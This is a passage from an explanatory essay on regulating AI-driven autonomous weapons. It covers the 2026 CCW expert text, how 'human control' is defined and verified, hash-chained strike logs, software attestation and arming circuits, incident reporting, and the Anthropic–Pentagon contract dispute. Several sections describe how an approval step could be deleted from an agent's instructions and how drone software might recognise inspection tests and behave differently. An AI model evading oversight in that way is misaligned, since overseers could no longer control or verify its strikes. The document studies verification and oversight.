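States that want a treaty could write one outside the CCW, as supporters of the ban on anti-personnel mines did in 1997. Like a CCW protocol, it would bind only those that joined. 日本時事新聞 points out that Japan would take on duties under such rules while North Korea, Russia and possibly China stayed outside them. Members can also leave, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the mine ban after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A treaty without the main military powers might still discourage exports and shape what other armies consider acceptable, but it would not restrain the armies most likely to field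 reasoning weapons first.

### What the experts agreed in September

The conference endorsed the text that the expert group had adopted by consensus on 4 September. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented it to a preparatory meeting, according to an automatic transcript, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. His summary and the Japanese report include these measures:

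- States should use autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command.
- They should set appropriate limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the scale of an operation.
- They should be able to stop or disable the weapon as far as feasible.
- People must be able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.
- States should guard against bias in data and AI models, and against automation bias.
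- Nobody can transfer responsibility for using the weapon to a machine.

Although this looks like much of what the ICRC wants, it sets no fixed limits. At the river, a commander could call ten minutes or ten hours an "appropriate" duration. The ICRC complained that the group had confirmed general principles without agreeing on what to prohibit or restrict. A ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but was dropped from the final text, which also lacks the ban on targeting people that the ICRC (2026) had asked for again in August.

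Governments also disagree about what they accepted. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that "must" in the text reflects only duties each state already has, and that nothing in the text requires constant, direct human control. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, though it still considered the text a solid basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes the report as "significantly watered down".

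States disagreed over whether the text should say "human judgment and control", as earlier drafts did, or "control and human judgment", as the final text does. "Human" could describe both nouns in the old order, but the new order might let software supply the control. Egypt objected that a state could claim to comply merely by fitting a safety device to the machine, according to OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, a Korean campaigner's account of the session. Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China preferred the old order, while the United States, Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea wanted the new one.

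Ireland and Norway did limit the damage by getting a sentence added. Under it, people must judge which measures the law requires and carry them out, no matter how an army exercises control. In the river example, these measures might include a smaller search area and a way to halt the drones when civilians appear. The sentence makes it harder to leave everything to a built-in safety device, but it requires people to judge only the measures, not each truck.

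### Whether the rules cover an agent that recommends

Whether a rule on autonomous weapons applies depends first on how the rule defines them. If the agent at the river proposes a strike on truck four and sends a short clip, and an officer taps "approve" after five seconds, then by Davidovic's account the agent has made most of the decisions that matter.

The September definition covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by their operator. The CCW GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 had required the components to be "functionally integrated". The chair said the new wording means the same, but Aurel Sari doubts this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). In a network, one camera may find the target, a program elsewhere may check it, and the closest weapon may fire. The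 combination can change with every attack. Sari argues that, read literally, the new wording could make a sensor or an analysis program part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can contribute to an attack, and that it might then need a weapon review.

That reading could cover the agent at the river if the army has connected it to the armed drones and an operator could switch off the approval step. But the same paragraph excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and the timing. The army would say that the officer chose both by approving truck four. Davidovic could reply that the agent chose the truck and the officer agreed. The definition does not settle which is right.

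A definition based on capability would make inspection easier, because inspectors would only have to establish what a system can do, regardless of how its operators use it. The ICRC (2026) urged states not to weaken or narrow this definition. However, it is too broad for a ban, because it would cover a drone that always waits for approval but has an autonomous mode installed. It works better for imposing duties such as testing and record-keeping, which armies could reasonably accept for a much wider range of systems than a ban.

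The kinds of rule on offer would treat the recommending agent differently:

| Rule | Would it cover the agent that recommends truck four? | What an outsider would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on selecting and attacking without a person | Probably not, because an officer approved the strike | Whether a person approved each strike, and on what basis |
| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | No, if formal approval means the weapon is not autonomous | What the software looks for and whom it has hit |
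| Ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons | Only if states extend it to software that recommends | Whether crews can foresee what the system will do |
| Limits on area, duration and number of strikes | They restrict the drones, but not how the agent picks among the trucks | Flight records and warheads used |
| Duties to test, log and report | Yes, if they apply to all software that helps choose targets | Whether the tests were realistic and the records complete |

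An officer's tap is therefore enough to exempt the agent from the strictest rules. The duties to test, log and report would apply to it most easily, but they would not forbid anything. An army could test the agent, record a high error rate and use it anyway, unless another rule set a maximum error rate.

States could close part of this gap by defining what counts as approval. A person would have to see the evidence for and against a strike and have enough time to judge it. For strikes near civilians, a protocol might limit each supervisor to receiving one approval request every two minutes. With eight drones at the river, the army would have to add supervisors or have the software send fewer requests. The limit could be looser for targets that are easier to recognise.

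A cap on requests per person is much easier to check than a duty to exercise "meaningful" control. The cap can't make anyone think, since a bored officer could wait two minutes before tapping, but it would stop an army from giving one person a workload that makes judgement impossible.

### The same drone with a different setting

Suppose the army declares that an officer approves every strike by its eight drones. Each drone requests approval and waits for it before firing. An engineer can remove that step by changing one setting. If a language-model agent runs the drones, the step may be only a sentence in its instructions, and somebody can change "wait for the officer's approval" to "proceed if the officer does not answer within ten seconds". Neither change would show in the drones' airframe, warhead or range, or in video of the explosion.

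Limits on nuclear missiles were easier to verify than limits on autonomous drones would be, because satellites could photograph silos and nobody could build or remove a silo overnight. An army that had removed the human approval step from its drones could restore it minutes before an inspection.

Wreckage from an attack can sometimes help show whether a person approved the target. If a drone had no radio receiver and no cable, nobody can have approved its target after launch, though somebody might have chosen it beforehand. A receiver in the wreckage shows only that somebody could have sent an approval.

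### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that states keep records of human control over each attack and use cryptography to protect them from later changes. A simple version gives each log entry a short code, called a *hash*:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

A standard hash function turns any data into a string of fixed length, called a hash. The hash of each log entry depends on that entry and on the previous hash, so changing one entry changes its hash and every hash after it. Every evening, the army sends the latest hash to an outside body. The hash does not reveal the entries' contents, so the army can keep its operations secret. If investigators later ask for a day's records, they recompute the hashes and compare the last one with the one sent that evening.

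A match shows that nobody has altered the records since that evening, but not that they were true to begin with or that the army logged every strike. If the entry for truck four contains the officer's digital signature, a person or program with the officer's key approved the strike, and a program could be set to approve everything.

The times in the log could expose some approvals that no human properly reviewed. If an officer approved each of 200 requests within a second of receiving it, either a program was answering or the officer wasn't looking. An army that wanted to cheat could add random delays, but one that had let supervision become careless probably wouldn't.

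Inspectors could check a random sample of the records rather than all of them. Suppose the log contains 1,000 strikes, of which 20 lack a valid approval. If inspectors choose 100 at random, they have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20. But sampling the log would not detect strikes that the army never recorded.

To find unlogged strikes, inspectors could compare the log with the army's stock of warheads. If 1,040 warheads have left the stock and the log contains 1,000 strikes, the army has to account for the other 40. Some will have been on drones that crashed or were shot down. The army could hide unlogged strikes by reporting them as such losses, but the false reports would have to match its supply records.

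### Inspecting software and limiting hardware

Inspectors can also use hashes to check that a drone is running approved software. After engineers test and approve a version, an outside body keeps its hash. Inspectors later compute the hash of the software on the drone and compare the two. They do not have to read the source code, which matters because Türkiye stated in September that nothing in the expert text requires states to share source code or training data.

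The check has to cover the model and also the agent's written instructions and stored memory, because changing either of these can change which trucks it attacks. A match proves only that the drone contained the approved version during the inspection, not that this version behaves well or that the drone carried it a week earlier.

A secure chip could extend the check over time. Each time the drone starts up, the chip records which software it loaded and signs the record with a key that the army cannot copy. This works only if outsiders trust the chip and know that it controls what runs. An army could also use a computer on the ground to send the drone its program for attacking without approval, and the chip would not detect it.

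Inspectors might instead jam a drone's link on a test range and see whether it attacks anyway. An attack could expose a false claim of human control, but the absence of one would prove little, because the drone's software might recognise the test and behave differently. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. Researchers discovered the higher emissions by measuring cars on ordinary roads. Inspectors could not check drones the same way, because they cannot accompany them on real attacks.

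Hardware limits are harder to reverse than software limits. An engineer could put the approval step in a separate circuit that arms the warhead only when it receives a signed message containing the target's position and the time. The agent would not hold the key, so it could not forge the message or arm the warhead without one. American nuclear weapons have long had coded locks that serve a similar purpose. Inspectors could take a few drones apart and check the wiring, and an army could not quickly convert thousands of them.

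The circuit still can't verify who sent the message. If the army gives the key to a program on the ground, the drones attack without human approval yet pass inspection. The circuit also prevents strikes when an enemy jams the link, which is when armies most want autonomy. Armies might agree to install the circuit on drones used in towns but refuse it for weapons that hunt air-defence radars.

A limit on a drone's computing power might keep a large language model off the drone, but it would still allow simple image recognition, which needs much less computing power. The drone could therefore carry software that recognises only a human shape, but not the software that might recognise a wounded soldier.

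These methods work for a government that has declared its weapons and wants to prove it is complying, but none would find drones that a state had hidden. They would do even less against armed groups, because a group that builds drones from commercial parts will not install an arming circuit. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports a warning from the UN human rights office that armed groups and criminal organisations could get autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit them. A ban could still stop arms manufacturers from selling finished weapons to such groups.

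A government can do much of this checking on its own army without a treaty. In a note published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute identifies procurement as the stage when officials specify how people will interact with a weapon and carry out legal reviews. A defence ministry could refuse to buy drones that lack a tamper-evident log. But a ministry in a hurry can waive its own conditions, and other countries have no way of knowing.

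### What incident reports can reveal

Aviation became safer partly because airlines and investigators shared information about accidents and near misses. An army that reported every strike on the wrong target could help others find flaws in software they all used. For example, a report that drones had mistaken water tankers for fuel tankers might prevent the same mistake in other units.

The number of wrongful strikes an army reports is poor evidence of compliance. If one army reports 12 and another reports none, the second may be more careful, or it may not have looked. Commanders are also unlikely to report mistakes if prosecutors will use the reports against them. Civil aviation often protects people who report honest errors, but families of people killed by a drone may reasonably object to giving commanders the same protection. A system could bar prosecutors from using the reports but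 let them gather the same facts independently.

Outside investigators can estimate how much is missing. Suppose the army reports 40 wrongful strikes, a human rights group documents 30 by interviewing witnesses, and 12 appear on both lists. If the lists are independent, the group has found 12 out of the army's 40, or 30 per cent. Its 30 cases should then be about 30 per cent of the total:

total ≈ 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

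The two lists together contain 58 strikes, so about 42 would be missing from both. The estimate is probably too low, because an attack that kills many people near a town is more likely to appear on both lists than one that kills a shepherd. Investigators would also need the logs to distinguish wrongful strikes by autonomous weapons from those by piloted drones.

### When the supplier sets the terms

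Companies that make language models can restrict their use by contract long before governments agree on a protocol. Anthropic tried this in 2026 during contract talks with the Pentagon, insisting that its Claude models not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use them for all lawful purposes.

On 27 February Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*). The same day President Trump said he had ordered the federal government to stop using the company's products within six months. On 4 March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep the department and its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work. Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Rita Lin, a federal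 judge in California, temporarily blocked the designation.

Lin ruled against the government again on 27 August. *Judge* (Huamani, 2026) reports that she found officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising them, and had no sound basis for believing it would sabotage its model. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, she also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company after the designation, which did not fit a genuine fear of sabotage.

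Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, declared Anthropic "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" despite a federal judge's ruling. He may have been responding to either the March or the August decision. His claim could be compatible with both, because the Pentagon had also designated the company separately under a different law. At last report, Anthropic's challenge to that separate designation was pending in the federal appeals court in Washington, and the government was expected to appeal the August ruling.

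Lin ruled on whether the government could punish the company. Who should decide how an army uses AI is a separate question, and both sides have a serious argument.

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officers under them answer for how a country fights, while a company's executives do not. Voters can remove a government over its weapons policy, but they can't remove a chief executive. If each supplier could add conditions, a commander might find in the middle of an operation that one program allows a strike and another blocks it. A supplier could also change its conditions later, for commercial or political reasons.

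Anthropic argues that the maker knows the product's faults better than the buyer and should not have to supply it for a use it considers unsafe. A firm that makes car brakes can refuse to sell them for aircraft without taking control of aviation. Anthropic refused to supply its models for autonomous weapons largely because of concerns about reliability, and the test results for current models give it good grounds. The Pentagon could still go to another supplier, so the refusal was not a veto. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the evening of 27 February.

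In a hearing on 30 July, government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like physical hardware. That is a reason to worry about what a supplier might have hidden in a model. It also supports the company, because if the Pentagon can't evaluate a model well enough to rule out sabotage, it can't easily show that the model is safe to put in charge of a weapon.

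The argument for a maker's right to refuse is strongest when the refusal concerns what its product can do reliably, the maker states its terms before the sale, and the buyer has alternatives. The argument would be weaker if a company controlled the only adequate model and used that position to decide which wars a country could fight. A government could reasonably respond by insisting that it not depend on any single supplier.

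A supplier's terms of use have the same gap as a ban on autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused to let its models be used in fully autonomous weapons, but that refusal does not cover an agent that recommends a target to an officer. The company would also struggle to check how an army used its model on a secret network, and the maker of a model that anyone can download has almost no way to enforce its terms.

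OpenAI's agreement reportedly bars the company's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where human control is required. The clause's effect depends on who sets that requirement. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon can change the directive without asking OpenAI.
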